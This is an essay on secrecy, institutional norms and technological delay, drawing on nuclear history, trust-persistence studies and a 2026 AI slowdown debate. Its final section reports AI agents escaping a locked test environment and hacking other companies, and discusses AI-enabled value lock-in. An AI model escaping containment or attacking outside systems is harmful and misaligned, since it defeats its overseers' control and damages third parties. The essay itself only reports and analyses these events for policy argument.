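General Leslie Groves took charge of the American bomb project in September 1942 and divided it into compartments, so that people learned only what they needed for their own jobs. *Open Secrecy and Social Capital in Technological Innovation* (Borpujari, 2021) describes how coloured badges showed what each person was allowed to know. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, almost 5,000 people ran machines for separating uranium without knowing why. One woman in a laundry held clean uniforms up to an instrument all day and sent back any that made it click.

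These rules sometimes delayed the work. Abelson, by then working for the US Navy, had found a way to enrich uranium, which means raising the share of the isotope needed for a bomb. The Manhattan Project was struggling to do the same but would not share its progress with him. He had to pass word of his method to Los Alamos, the laboratory designing the bomb, through a man he met in the balcony of a Washington theatre. The project then used his method as the first stage of enrichment. Groves later called the delay "one of the things that I regret the most".

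Secrecy could also make the work more dangerous. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled that workers at Oak Ridge were storing uranium dissolved in water without knowing that water lets a chain reaction start with much less uranium. The army had not wanted to tell them, but Los Alamos insisted, and Feynman went to explain.

Borpujari finds that managers kept adjusting the secrecy as the work changed, and calls this "adaptive secrecy" in the published version of the study, *Adaptive Secrecy in the Making of the Atomic Bomb*. At first, scientists weren't sure which results were worth hiding. As the project grew, recruiters told people that it was secret and might help end the war, but not what it was. At Los Alamos, J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, held weekly meetings where scientists with the highest clearance could discuss one another's work.

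The Manhattan Project worked partly because its managers relaxed secrecy where it did the most harm, though we can't tell from a single successful project how much these adjustments helped. They may help to explain Kantrowitz's claim that secrecy can work for a short time in an emergency.

Congress paid about $2 billion for the Manhattan Project, but because of secrecy only a handful of its members knew what the money was for. In 1943 Senator Harry Truman, whose committee investigated waste in war spending, asked about one of the project's factories. The Secretary of War asked him not to investigate, and he agreed. Truman got a full briefing only after he became president in April 1945.

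The Soviet Union was better informed. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, gave Soviet agents a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and other spies supplied more. In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested a close copy of that bomb. The historian Alex Wellerstein told D'Agostino (2021) that Soviet scientists used Fuchs's information to coordinate their research and check their own results, rather than simply treating it as a blueprint. The historian David Holloway thought they could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spies, so perfect secrecy might have delayed them by two or three years.

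### Information that is born secret

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 moved control of nuclear energy from the army to a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). According to *Classification under the Atomic Energy Act*, this law and its 1954 successor are the only American statutes that set up a programme to restrict the spread of information, though the patent secrecy laws come close.

The Act created a category called restricted data, which covers information about making and using nuclear weapons, producing the material for them, and using that material to generate power. Most government information becomes secret only when an official decides it should, but restricted data is "born secret", meaning that it is secret as soon as it exists and remains so until officials decide to release it.

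The rule applies even to information the government had no part in producing. If a retired engineer worked out a new bomb design at home, she could not legally publish it. Secrecy News' *Nuclear Secrecy* (2021) reports that the government last classified privately produced information in 2001, and calls the policy constitutionally questionable.

Wellerstein's history of the system, *Restricted Data* (2021), suggests that it could easily have turned out differently. Many scientists who had helped run wartime secrecy expected the strictest rules to end with the war. Oppenheimer wanted to focus on controlling nuclear materials rather than documents. According to Wilson's review of the book, *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* (2021), the legal category of restricted data might never have existed if Groves had not leaked news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada while Congress was working on the law.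 Wellerstein believes about three people wrote the clause that created the category.

By the mid-1960s, he thinks, the system was so established that officials found it hard to imagine an alternative, partly because they consider one fact at a time. Releasing the size of a nozzle might slightly help some physicists, but in the worst case it might help a hostile country build a bomb, and nobody could take the information back, so keeping it secret for a few more years seems sensible. Officials who reason this way about thousands of facts end up with an enormous collection of secrets that nobody would have chosen as a whole.

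Unlike the decay that Kantrowitz described, this harm doesn't require anyone to become corrupt. In the system's records, Wellerstein found mostly reasonable people who disagreed about what to release. But the harm can grow over time. He told D'Agostino that so much secrecy has discouraged people from discussing nuclear policy at all, even when the facts are public. Some scholars, for instance, assume they can't usefully discuss the president's power to order a nuclear attack.

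Wellerstein also thinks secrecy helped the American stockpile grow so large. It peaked at about 31,000 warheads in 1967, a figure the government did not publish until 2010. The Soviet Union later built even more, so the rivalry would probably have produced huge stockpiles anyway. But American voters could hardly object to the size of their country's stockpile if they didn't know it.

### The *Progressive* case

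In 1979 Howard Morland, a journalist with little training in physics, figured out roughly how a hydrogen bomb works by interviewing weapons scientists and reading encyclopedia articles, including one by Edward Teller, who had helped invent the bomb. The government sued *The Progressive*, the magazine that planned to publish his article.

A judge blocked the article in March, although Morland had never had access to secret documents. In September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter containing much of the same information. The government dropped its case, and the magazine published the article that autumn. No higher court decided whether the government can forbid people to publish nuclear information they worked out for themselves.

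The law delayed a determined journalist by about six months, and the lawsuit revealed that his drawings were roughly right. By then five countries had tested hydrogen bombs, so the secret was less valuable than in the early 1950s. Restricting data may still be useful, since a secret known only to a few people in guarded laboratories would be much harder to work out from encyclopedias.

### Hiding experiments on people

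Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working for the bomb project and its successor injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium. They wanted to know how quickly the body gets rid of it, so that they could protect workers. In 1994 President Clinton appointed the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE) to investigate these and many other experiments. The committee reported in 1995.

The committee found clear evidence that officials had used secrecy to protect themselves. According to ACHRE's *The AEC's Reaction*, in December 1946 a senior medical officer recommended releasing a report on two of the patients. Two months later an AEC official called the report dangerous, because no document showed that the patients had consented and publication might lead to "a devastating lawsuit". The AEC kept the report secret. In another 1947 memo, quoted in Deseret News' *Fear of suits, bad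 publicity fueled secrecy* (1994), the AEC ordered officials to classify documents on human experiments that might "have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits".

In 1947 the AEC also set better rules for future experiments. Patients had to consent in writing, and doctors had to have some hope of helping them. But the AEC would release reports of earlier secret experiments only if those experiments had met the same standards, and none of the plutonium injections had. Rules meant to protect patients therefore became a reason to hide how doctors had treated them. A fuller report on the injections, written in 1950, became the basis for many plutonium safety procedures, but the public could not get it until 1971.

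ACHRE found that officials sometimes lied as well. The AEC denied carrying out human experiments, and researchers used a cover story when collecting the bones of stillborn babies to measure radioactive fallout. Officials also discouraged people from discussing some information they had never classified.

These findings support Kantrowitz's view that secrecy invites abuse, but they don't fit his account of gradual decay very well. The AEC began concealing the experiments within months of opening. Its early leaders and medical advisers had come from open science, and ACHRE reports that they already knew secrecy could be corrosive. As with MKULTRA, good habits learned elsewhere did not prevent early abuse.

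The AEC and the military improved in that they rarely classified research on human subjects from about 1950. But as late as the early 1970s, officials reportedly cited bad publicity as a reason for hiding details of the plutonium injections. The abuse of secrecy may have continued without growing. It's hard to be sure, because ACHRE investigated particular episodes and didn't measure how often officials misused secrecy in each decade, and some important records no longer existed.

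The concealment also damaged trust. People who had lived near nuclear tests told ACHRE that they still wondered whether the government had told them everything. The Department of Energy had inherited the AEC's weapons work, and its advisers concluded in *Responsible Openness* that decades of secrecy had made people suspicious of the department and made its work harder.

### Attempts at repair

In November 1993 the *Albuquerque Tribune* identified several of the plutonium patients. The next month Hazel O'Leary, Clinton's Secretary of Energy, began releasing information on a scale that Secrecy News describes as unmatched since 1945. She disclosed the size of the government's stocks of plutonium and highly enriched uranium, and a complete list of American nuclear tests, about a fifth of which the government had never announced.

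The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments recommended compensation for people whose treatment the government had hidden to avoid embarrassment or liability. In 1996 the government agreed to pay $4.8 million to the families of 12 people whom doctors had injected with plutonium or uranium. President Clinton created a national commission on bioethics and ordered agencies to review their rules on human research.

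Congress set up a wider inquiry into secrecy, the Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy, led by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan. Its members included both Democrats and Republicans, and its 1997 report was unanimous. The commission described secrecy as a form of government regulation whose extent and content the public cannot know. A company can read a safety rule and complain that it is too strict, but citizens can't complain about a secret they don't know exists.

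According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Moynihan commission calls overhaul secrecy system*, the commission proposed that secrecy should normally end after 10 years unless an agency renewed it. To keep information secret beyond 30 years, an agency would have to show that releasing it would cause harm. Commission members introduced a bill to reform the system, but Congress never passed it. A national declassification centre, which the commission also proposed, eventually opened under President Obama.

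Wellerstein is struck by how little has changed since the Cold War. In 1998 Congress ordered officials to recheck declassified records for nuclear secrets. Secrecy News is more hopeful about what a determined leader can do, but accepts that O'Leary's successors were more like her predecessors than like her. Her disclosures survived them because nobody can take back a published fact. That makes officials reluctant to release anything, but it also makes reforms like hers partly permanent.

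The repair came almost fifty years after the first experiments, when many of the patients had died. It was still possible because journalists, elected politicians and scientists outside the secret system remained able and willing to investigate that system despite the secrecy.

### How much delay did secrecy buy?

The most important secret of the Manhattan Project was that an atomic bomb was possible. Shapin, a historian of science, points out that the destruction of Hiroshima in August 1945 revealed this to the world. Other governments then knew that money spent on developing a bomb would not be wasted.

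An American experiment suggests that keeping the bomb's design secret would delay others by only a few years. In 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore in California asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a nuclear bomb from published sources. By 1967 they had a credible design for a plutonium bomb. They had an advantage over physicists in 1945, because the government had since published a good deal about the subject.

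Even those few years may not have delayed any country's first bomb. Suppose a country needs eight years to produce plutonium and three to design a bomb. If it does both at once, it has a bomb after eight years, even if secrecy doubles the design time to six. Secrecy about the design delays the bomb only if designing it takes longer than producing the material.

Secrecy about how to make the material is therefore more useful. In the 1970s the engineer A. Q. Khan took designs for uranium-enriching machines from the Netherlands to Pakistan, which probably saved Pakistan a lot of time. But Libya later bought similar machines and a bomb design from Khan's network, and had not enriched any uranium with them when it gave up its weapons program in 2003. As Wellerstein told D'Agostino, written instructions are rarely enough without practical skill and a large industry.

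He thinks politics, cost, treaties, alliances and sabotage have usually mattered more than secrecy in determining which countries get nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only nine do today. Several countries that had the necessary scientists and industry, including Sweden and South Korea, chose to stop or gave in to American pressure, which secrecy can't explain.

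These cases suggest that secrecy delayed some programmes by a few years at most, while control of materials, treaties and pressure from allies prevented others from succeeding. Nobody has measured the delay well. Wellerstein takes seriously the argument that even a short delay could give diplomats more time. The United States had four years before the first Soviet test. In 1946 it proposed international control of nuclear materials, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan, and both countries spent the next decades building more bombs. The main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons opened for signature only in 1968. A delay of a few years could have had a permanent effect if secrecy kept even one undecided country without a bomb until then.

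## Would damage to norms last long enough to shape the far future?

The American government took almost fifty years to make amends for its plutonium experiments, but that is a tiny fraction of the billion years that Earth may stay habitable. Bradshaw's objection holds only if the damage to norms lasts far longer or has permanent effects.

### What the norms do

Bradshaw did not list the norms he worried about. Kantrowitz's essay suggests one candidate, open criticism, which exposes errors that a project's leaders have missed or want to protect.

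Accountability limits abuse by making powerful people explain their actions to someone who can punish or dismiss them. Without accountability, criticism achieves little. Internal criticism of the CIA's drug experiments, for example, did not stop them.

When power is dispersed, no single ruler or organisation can decide for everyone, so mistakes are easier to reverse. In 1948 the Soviet government suppressed genetics in favour of Trofim Lysenko's false theories about heredity. Biologists in other countries carried on, and when Soviet officials abandoned Lysenko in the 1960s, Soviet scientists could learn from foreign research. If a world government had suppressed genetics, there would have been no foreign research to learn from.

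Secrecy threatens criticism and accountability more directly than it threatens dispersed power. It concentrates power only if people with access to secrets use them to gain an advantage over others. An intelligence agency might do this, but a journal editor who removes a dangerous method from a paper almost certainly won't.

### Why long-termists want to keep their options open

Even a wise and kind government might need critics, because perhaps nobody yet knows what a good future is. Bostrom imagines a fully reliable genie that offers to grant humanity any wish about its future. Even if everyone agreed on a wish, he thinks they would face a serious existential risk, because the future they chose might only seem ideal. He concludes that people who are deeply unsure about their ultimate aims should preserve, and if possible improve, their ability to recognise what is valuable and steer towards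 it.

Toby Ord and William MacAskill have a similar idea, which they call the long reflection. In *The Precipice*, Ord suggests that humanity should first make itself safe from existential risk, then work out what kind of future would be best, and only then try to bring it about. People would avoid irreversible choices, such as redesigning human nature or settling distant galaxies, until they had thought carefully. Long-termists needn't mind if the reflection takes centuries. Bostrom thinks getting the setup right matters so much more than speed that he calls even a delay of several million years "brief".

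The reflection would depend on open criticism, because people would have to question values that nearly everyone accepted. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill describes Benjamin Lay, an eighteenth-century Quaker who campaigned against slavery when many Pennsylvania Quakers owned slaves. The Quakers expelled him, but in 1758, a year before his death, they agreed to discipline members who traded in slaves. If someone had fixed humanity's values in 1700, acceptance of slavery would probably have been among them.

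The economist Robin Hanson thinks the long reflection is a terrible idea. To stop everyone from making irreversible changes, the world would need a very powerful government, which might never agree that the time for reflection was over. This is a serious problem, since the plan would sacrifice dispersed power to protect open criticism. MacAskill acknowledges the paradox that people may have to lock in some institutions to keep everything else open. But the norms would still be valuable even if the long reflection never happened, because any society that might be wrong about something important needs a way to find out.

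### How long mistrust can last

Bradshaw's third premise, that damage to norms spreads and lasts, is easier to test. Some of the best-known evidence comes from Africa, where the slave trades lasted more than 400 years. Raiders captured most of the early victims in wars, but people later began to betray their own neighbours. In the 1840s the missionary Sigismund Koelle asked 144 former slaves in Sierra Leone how they had lost their freedom. Kidnappers had taken just over 40 per cent of them, and relatives or friends had sold almost 20 per cent.

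*The Slave Trade and the Origins of Mistrust in Africa* (Nunn and Wantchekon, 2011) examined whether the slave trade still affects how much people trust one another. It estimated how many people the Atlantic and Indian Ocean trades had taken from each ethnic group, relative to the size of the group's land, and compared these estimates with a 2005 survey of 17 African countries. In the survey, about 20,000 people from 185 groups rated their trust in others from "not at all" to "a lot".

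People whose ancestors had suffered most from the slave trade were less trusting. Each additional standard deviation in a group's losses was associated with a fall of about 0.16 standard deviations in trust in neighbours, 0.13 in trust in relatives and 0.11 in trust in the local council. For comparison, a student 0.16 standard deviations below average still does better than about 44 per cent of the class. All the measured factors apart from country together explained only 5.4 per cent of the variation in trust in neighbours. The slave trade accounted for between 16 and 27 per cent of that, or about 1 per cent of the total variation.

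Groups that already distrusted one another might have been more likely to sell their members. To check this, Nunn and Wantchekon used each group's distance from the coast, which strongly affected how many people slave traders took but probably did not affect trust in other ways. They again found that more slave trading led to less trust. In their samples from Europe and Asia, they found no clear relationship between trust and distance from the coast.

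They also looked at people who had moved, since movers take their beliefs with them but leave the local courts and police behind. The history of a person's ethnic group mattered at least twice as much as the history of the place where they now lived. If this is right, better institutions alone may not restore trust quickly.

The economist Guido Tabellini has modelled how such damage could sustain itself. Parents who have learned not to cooperate pass this on to their children, who vote for weaker institutions when they grow up. People can then cheat more easily, which gives the next generation good reason for distrust. This is close to the mechanism Bradshaw's argument needs, because it explains how damaged norms could spread to institutions that had nothing to do with the original harm.

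But Nunn and Wantchekon don't claim that the damage is permanent. They measured it only about a century after the trade ended, and it may still be fading. They cite a study by Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln, who found that after more than forty years of communism, East Germans supported government intervention more than West Germans did. The study estimated that this difference would take 20 to 40 years to disappear.

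### What the Habsburgs left behind

Good institutions can have lasting effects too. The Habsburg Empire, which collapsed in 1918, had a reputation for honest and competent officials. Its old border runs through present-day Poland, Ukraine, Romania, Serbia and Montenegro. *The empire is dead, long live the empire!* (Becker, Boeckh and colleagues, 2016) used a 2006 survey to compare people who lived in the same country and close to the old border, but on opposite sides of it. Both groups had therefore shared the same national laws for generations.

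People on the former Habsburg side trusted the courts and police more and were less likely to pay them bribes. *The Habsburg Empire and the long half-life of economic institutions* (Becker and Woessmann, 2013), a summary of the research, reports that this difference disappeared when the researchers tested hypothetical borders 100 kilometres further in or out. It also reports that the two sides had been similar in the size of their medieval towns and their access to trade routes.

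The effect of Habsburg rule did not clearly extend to trust in other people, the president or parliament. Becker and Woessmann think it came from people's dealings with local officials. They doubt that families alone passed the norms on, because so many people moved or fled in the twentieth century. Schools and everyday contact within communities may have helped.

This gives Bradshaw's objection mixed support. Norms about officials can apparently survive two world wars and decades of communism. But they seem to have spread through ordinary dealings with courts and police, and most citizens never deal with a weapons laboratory or an intelligence agency. Secrecy in those institutions would have to affect citizens in some other way, perhaps through the news.

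East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, reached ordinary people by recruiting huge numbers of them as informers. Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch compared neighbouring counties across the borders between Stasi districts, some of which had many more informers than others. After reunification, people in the more heavily watched counties were less trusting and less likely to vote. East Germany is probably the closest of these cases to the monitoring that Bostrom imagined, but it is less relevant to classified research, because people there had reason to fear that a friend was reporting on them.

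### Doubts about these studies

The economic historian Morgan Kelly suspects that many findings of this kind are spurious. Places near one another tend to be alike, so a hundred neighbouring villages may provide little more evidence than one. Researchers who treat the villages as independent will often find strong matches between old maps and new ones that are due to chance.

In *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019), Kelly examined 27 studies from leading journals. He replaced the historical cause in each with random numbers, arranged so that nearby places had similar values. In most of the studies, the random numbers often predicted the modern outcome better than the real cause did.

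Nunn and Wantchekon had allowed for similarities between places up to five degrees (roughly 550 kilometres) apart, and this made almost no difference to the precision of their results. But this would miss patterns that stretch across larger parts of Africa. The fake borders in the Habsburg study are a better safeguard, because a general difference between west and east should have shown up at those borders too.

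Another historian, Gareth Austin, has criticised economists for what he calls the compression of history, by which he means connecting a cause to an outcome several centuries later and saying little about what happened in between. Between the end of the slave trade and 2005, Africans lived through colonial rule, independence and, in some countries, civil war. Nunn and Wantchekon tried to allow for differences in colonial rule, but acknowledge that they cannot tell exactly how mistrust passed from one generation to the next.

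Researchers also tend to choose cases where something seems to have survived, and a study that finds no trace of an old injustice may be harder to publish. The published cases are therefore better evidence that damage can last for centuries than of how often it does. Persistence also varies with local conditions. Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth found that attacks on Jews in the 1920s were more likely in German towns where people had murdered Jews during the Black Death, nearly 600 years earlier. The link was weaker in towns with a lot of trade or immigration.

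### How West Germany recovered

Between 1933 and 1945, the Nazis destroyed Germany's free press, its political parties and the independence of its courts. West Germany had a democratic constitution by 1949 and a constitutional court by 1951, and both have lasted.

People's attitudes took longer to change. In 1951 the Allensbach Institute asked West Germans when in the twentieth century their country had been best off. About 42 per cent chose the Nazi years before the war, and about 2 per cent chose the present. By 1970 around 80 per cent chose the present. The share who said most people can be trusted rose from about 13 per cent in 1953 to 39 per cent in 1976. These figures suggest that badly damaged norms can recover within about a generation.

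West Germany had unusual help, though. Foreign armies removed its government and supervised the new one, and its economy then grew very fast. It also had people who remembered how a democracy worked. Konrad Adenauer, who became chancellor in 1949 at 73, had been mayor of Cologne until the Nazis forced him out. Russia had been under communist rule for more than seventy years when the Soviet Union collapsed, so hardly anyone remembered democracy, and its new democratic institutions did not last.

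That comparison involves only two countries, which differed in many other ways. But it suggests that how long the damage lasts matters, and that recovery is easier when some people elsewhere have kept following the old norms. Plenty of such people remain when one agency is secretive, but there might be very few if every powerful country became secretive for a century.

### When temporary damage has permanent effects

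Even 600 years is less than a millionth of the time for which the Earth may stay habitable. Bostrom expects people to rebuild eventually if civilisation collapses, so anyone who predicts a permanent collapse needs to explain why they wouldn't. Similarly, it seems that anyone who predicts permanent damage to norms needs to explain why the norms wouldn't recover. Bostrom also argues that the longer a society survives, the more likely something is to disrupt any pattern it is stuck in.

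MacAskill describes one of the most successful attempts to make a society's values permanent. In ancient China, Confucians competed for influence with several other schools, including the Mohists. The Qin dynasty, which unified the country in 221 BC, tried to end the competition by burning rival books and imposing a harsh doctrine called Legalism, but the dynasty fell after about fifteen years. The Han dynasty later favoured Confucianism, which remained influential in Chinese government for most of the next two thousand years. Even so, the government abolished the Confucian civil service examinations in 1905, partly because China was losing to foreign rivals.

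In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AI that could do practically any mental work a person can) could make a lock-in last far longer. Human rulers die, and their successors often want something different. But people could copy an AI system exactly and store its goals as digital information.

Stored information decays, but engineers know how to repair it. Suppose a computer stores three copies of a piece of data, and each has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong at any time. If the computer regularly compares the copies and accepts the majority, the result will be wrong only when at least two copies are wrong at once, which happens about three times in a million. With five copies, this falls to about one in a hundred million. Copies in different places could also survive a fire or a war.

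A government could then use AI systems with fixed goals as its police, soldiers and officials. If a new situation made the goals unclear, these systems could consult a stored copy of the original system about what it would have wanted. Finnveden and his co-authors conclude that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could pursue its goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They claim this would be feasible, not that anyone is likely to do it.

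The argument depends on developers being able to give AI systems the goals they want, and on no rival being strong enough to overthrow the institution. Holden Karnofsky had earlier suggested that advanced AI could lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, he admitted that this was one of the weakest parts of his case, called his own discussion "pretty hand-wavy" and pointed out that no in-depth technical report supported it. Finnveden and his co-authors have since provided one, but it can't show that competition between powerful groups will ever stop.

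Temporary damage to norms could have permanent effects if it coincides with a decision that fixes the future. Suppose secrecy weakens a government's accountability for thirty years. In the 1950s, a later generation could have repaired this. But if the government gains control of a decisive AI system during that time, a few officials might choose the system's goals without having to answer to anyone, and accountability might return too late to make any difference.

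Healthy institutions wouldn't guarantee a good choice. Britain had a lively press and a strong parliament in 1750, but it was also a leading slave-trading nation. Damage to norms makes a bad lock-in more likely, but locking anything in so early may be the greater mistake.

### Comparing damaged institutions with extinction

Extinction is permanent, but people may be able to repair damaged institutions until someone locks the damage in. The reduction in extinction risk needed to justify secrecy therefore depends partly on whether repair or lock-in is likely to come first.

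Suppose, with invented numbers, that a policy of secrecy has a 20 per cent chance of seriously damaging a society's norms. Each year after the damage, there is a 4 per cent chance that people repair it and a 1 per cent chance that a lock-in happens, so the lock-in comes first one time in five. Suppose also that the damage makes a bad lock-in 30 percentage points more likely, and that a bad lock-in destroys 90 per cent of the future's value. The expected loss is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.9, or about 1.1 per cent of that value. For someone who cares only about the far future, secrecy is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 1.1 percentage points.

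| Yearly chance of repair | Yearly chance of lock-in | Chance that lock-in comes first | Extinction risk that secrecy must remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0% | 0% | Any amount |
| 4% | 0.1% | 2% | 0.1 points |
| 4% | 1% | 20% | 1.1 points |
| 1% | 1% | 50% | 2.7 points |
| 0.1% | 1% | 91% | 4.9 points |

Clancy's figures for engineered pandemics give some idea of how large the benefit of secrecy could be. The extinction risk he inferred from the biosecurity specialists' forecasts adds up to about 1.1 per cent over fifty years. Secrecy would have to remove nearly all of that risk to break even in the third row, but it would remove only part. The superforecasters' much lower estimate would not justify secrecy in any row where lock-in is possible.

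The answer is very different if the secrecy is less likely to damage norms. Withholding one method for making a virus deadlier, for example, might have a 0.02 per cent chance of seriously damaging a society's norms, rather than 20 per cent. All the thresholds would then be a thousand times lower, so even a very small reduction in extinction risk could be enough. Bradshaw's objection is much stronger against a large and permanent system of secrecy than against a few narrow exceptions.

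Some of the numbers also depend on moral judgements. Bostrom points out that extinction is a matter of fact, whereas calling a surviving civilisation badly flawed depends on what someone values. One person might think a comfortable but permanent dictatorship loses nearly everything worth having, and another that it loses half. Someone who cares mostly about people alive today might reject the whole calculation and still object to secrecy because of the abuses it allows.

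In the invented example, the damage and the lock-in are separate events, but they could have the same cause. If a government slows the spread of a decisive technology by developing it in secret, nobody can check the people who control it, and those same people could make their choices permanent. Delaying the technology everywhere would instead lower the yearly chance of lock-in and give everyone longer to repair whatever damage the delay had done.

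## Does slower technological change strengthen or weaken institutions?

Bradshaw's objection concerns secrecy, but the pace of change may affect institutions even without it. If laws, courts and professions adapt slowly, delaying a dangerous technology could help them keep up with it. But slower progress might also leave people poorer than they expected and less tolerant of one another. So even an open, well-managed delay could damage the norms Bradshaw wanted to protect.

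### The pacing problem

Legal scholars write about a "pacing problem", in which a technology changes faster than the rules that govern it. The law professor Gary Marchant and his colleagues put the phrase in the subtitle of a 2011 book. In 2009, Larry Downes, a writer on business and law, argued that technology changes exponentially while social, economic and legal systems change incrementally.

The sociologist William Ogburn had described much the same thing in 1922 and called it cultural lag. One of his examples was factory accidents. Machinery was injuring large numbers of American workers by about 1870, but an injured worker usually had to sue the employer and prove negligence, and many got nothing. The first lasting state law that compensated workers automatically came in 1911.

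| Problem | When it arose | When the law responded | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory injuries in the United States | About 1870 | 1911, when Wisconsin passed its compensation law | About 40 years |
| Police tapping telephones without a warrant | 1928, when the US Supreme Court held that the Constitution allowed it | 1967, when the Court changed its mind | 39 years |
| Test-tube babies in Britain | 1978, when doctors delivered the first one | 1990, when Parliament set up a licensing system | 12 years |

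These are famous cases, so they don't show how long a typical lag is. Regulators' records are more useful. In 2012 the GAO examined 58 standards that the American workplace-safety agency had issued since 1981. They took more than seven years on average, and the slowest took 19.

A lag of seven years does more harm when a technology spreads quickly. If a product's users double every year, it will have 128 times as many by the time a rule that takes seven years is ready. If they double every three and a half years, it will have only four times as many. By the time the rule arrives, people have built businesses and habits around the product, which is the entrenchment that worried Collingridge. New technologies also seem to be spreading faster. The economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention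 on average, with shorter lags for newer technologies.

Slower technological change would not necessarily produce better law. The GAO blamed OSHA's delays in setting workplace safety standards on procedural requirements, shifting priorities and the demanding standard that courts applied to its rules, and none of these would go away if technology slowed down. The legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses also points out that many new technologies need no new law. Existing fraud law, for example, already covers fraud committed by email.

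A growing gap also does not prove that control is failing. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) define the gap as what AI systems can do minus people's capacity to understand, monitor and stop them. They admit that nobody has an agreed way to measure either quantity. Existing safeguards might be more than adequate even as the gap widens, or already inadequate while it stays the same.

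### Does AI damage institutions because it is fast?

Much of the current argument about pace concerns AI. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, compares political institutions with Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello to another tree. He writes that AI models could hardly produce one coherent line of code four years earlier, whereas they now do most of the programming at the leading AI companies.

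Hartzog and Silbey (2025), law professors at Boston University, argue in *How AI Destroys Institutions* that the design of current AI systems, more than the pace of AI development, degrades institutions such as courts, universities and the press. They describe three kinds of damage. People lose skills when they hand skilled work to machines. Automated decisions remove occasions for colleagues to stop and argue, and make it harder to tell who is responsible. People also deal with one another less, so they have less chance to build trust and a shared purpose.

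Suppose a welfare office starts using AI to draft its decisions. A junior official used to write them and defend them to a senior colleague, but now she mostly clicks "approve". After five years she may be unable to spot a bad decision, and a claimant who appeals may find nobody who can explain the decision.

Hartzog and Silbey expect AI to harm institutions even when people use it in the best possible way. If they are right, developing AI more slowly would only postpone the damage, unless people used the time to redesign AI systems or decide where to keep them out. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2025), they warn that institutions will dissolve without rules to limit AI's spread.

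That is a very strong conclusion. Hartzog and Silbey quote researchers Chris Schmitz and Joanna Bryson, who believe AI could make a bureaucracy more transparent if humans stay accountable and can check that the system works. Hartzog and Silbey reply that people under pressure to save time or money will weaken such safeguards. Researchers could partly test this disagreement by comparing offices that adopted AI with similar ones that didn't, to see whether officials in the first group became worse at explaining and correcting their decisions.

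Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, praised the paper but wanted a narrower title. In *How Generative AI is destroying society*, he says the criticism applies to current approaches rather than to every possible AI. If he is right, a delay would be more useful, because better designs might arrive in the meantime.

Public trust in institutions was already falling, and a review on the law site Jotwell places the paper within that longer decline. Gallup's average measure of Americans' confidence in major institutions fell from 48 per cent in 1979 to 27 per cent in the summer of 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT. Hartzog and Silbey accept that institutions have been fragile for some time, and that slow and expensive ones lose people's trust. So a government that responds to fast technology by taking even longer over its decisions could lose more of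 that trust.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then said developers might have to slow down to give society time "to harden" around new capabilities.

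A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people signed it, including senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They feared that automated AI research could soon outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They wrote that companies and countries are competing too hard to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools for a coordinated slowdown. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

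The frontier lab employees who signed the open letter asked for the option to slow down, which is a smaller request than a slowdown. The blogger Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, thinks this is why so many people could sign. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. By one rough count, however, the signatories made up only about 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's.

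Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who signed, wanted AI companies to publish more about their training and safeguards immediately, because the public and policymakers cannot make democratic decisions about the pace of development without that information. This is openness in Kantrowitz's sense, and it would be useful even if nobody slowed development.

Zvi also quotes a harsher view from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The letter was meant to gain time for improving security and oversight. Soares thinks security measures would be futile against machines that rapidly improve themselves, and that the only real way to deal with such machines is not to build them. On his view, a few extra years for institutions would help mainly by giving people a chance to agree on a ban.

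Slowing down could also backfire. Anthropic warned in a June 2026 post that a slowdown might leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up (quoted in BizPac Review, *Anthropic calls for slowdown in global AI development*, 2026).

### Amodei's two essays

In September 2026, Amodei went further and called for a slowdown. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for his change of mind: AI had begun to help build better AI, which was speeding up progress, and the attack on Hugging Face had convinced him that a more capable group of agents could do catastrophic damage within 6 to 12 months. He proposed outside checks on AI companies, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments.

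He had not wanted a slowdown earlier. When people proposed a pause in 2023, he writes, the question was always "what would you do with the extra time?" Models then were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out a serious cyberattack, so researchers could learn little from them about how to prevent such behaviour. Today's models give researchers far more to study. He thinks another year or two of work before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. By this reasoning, the value of a year's delay depends heavily on how capable models are at the time.

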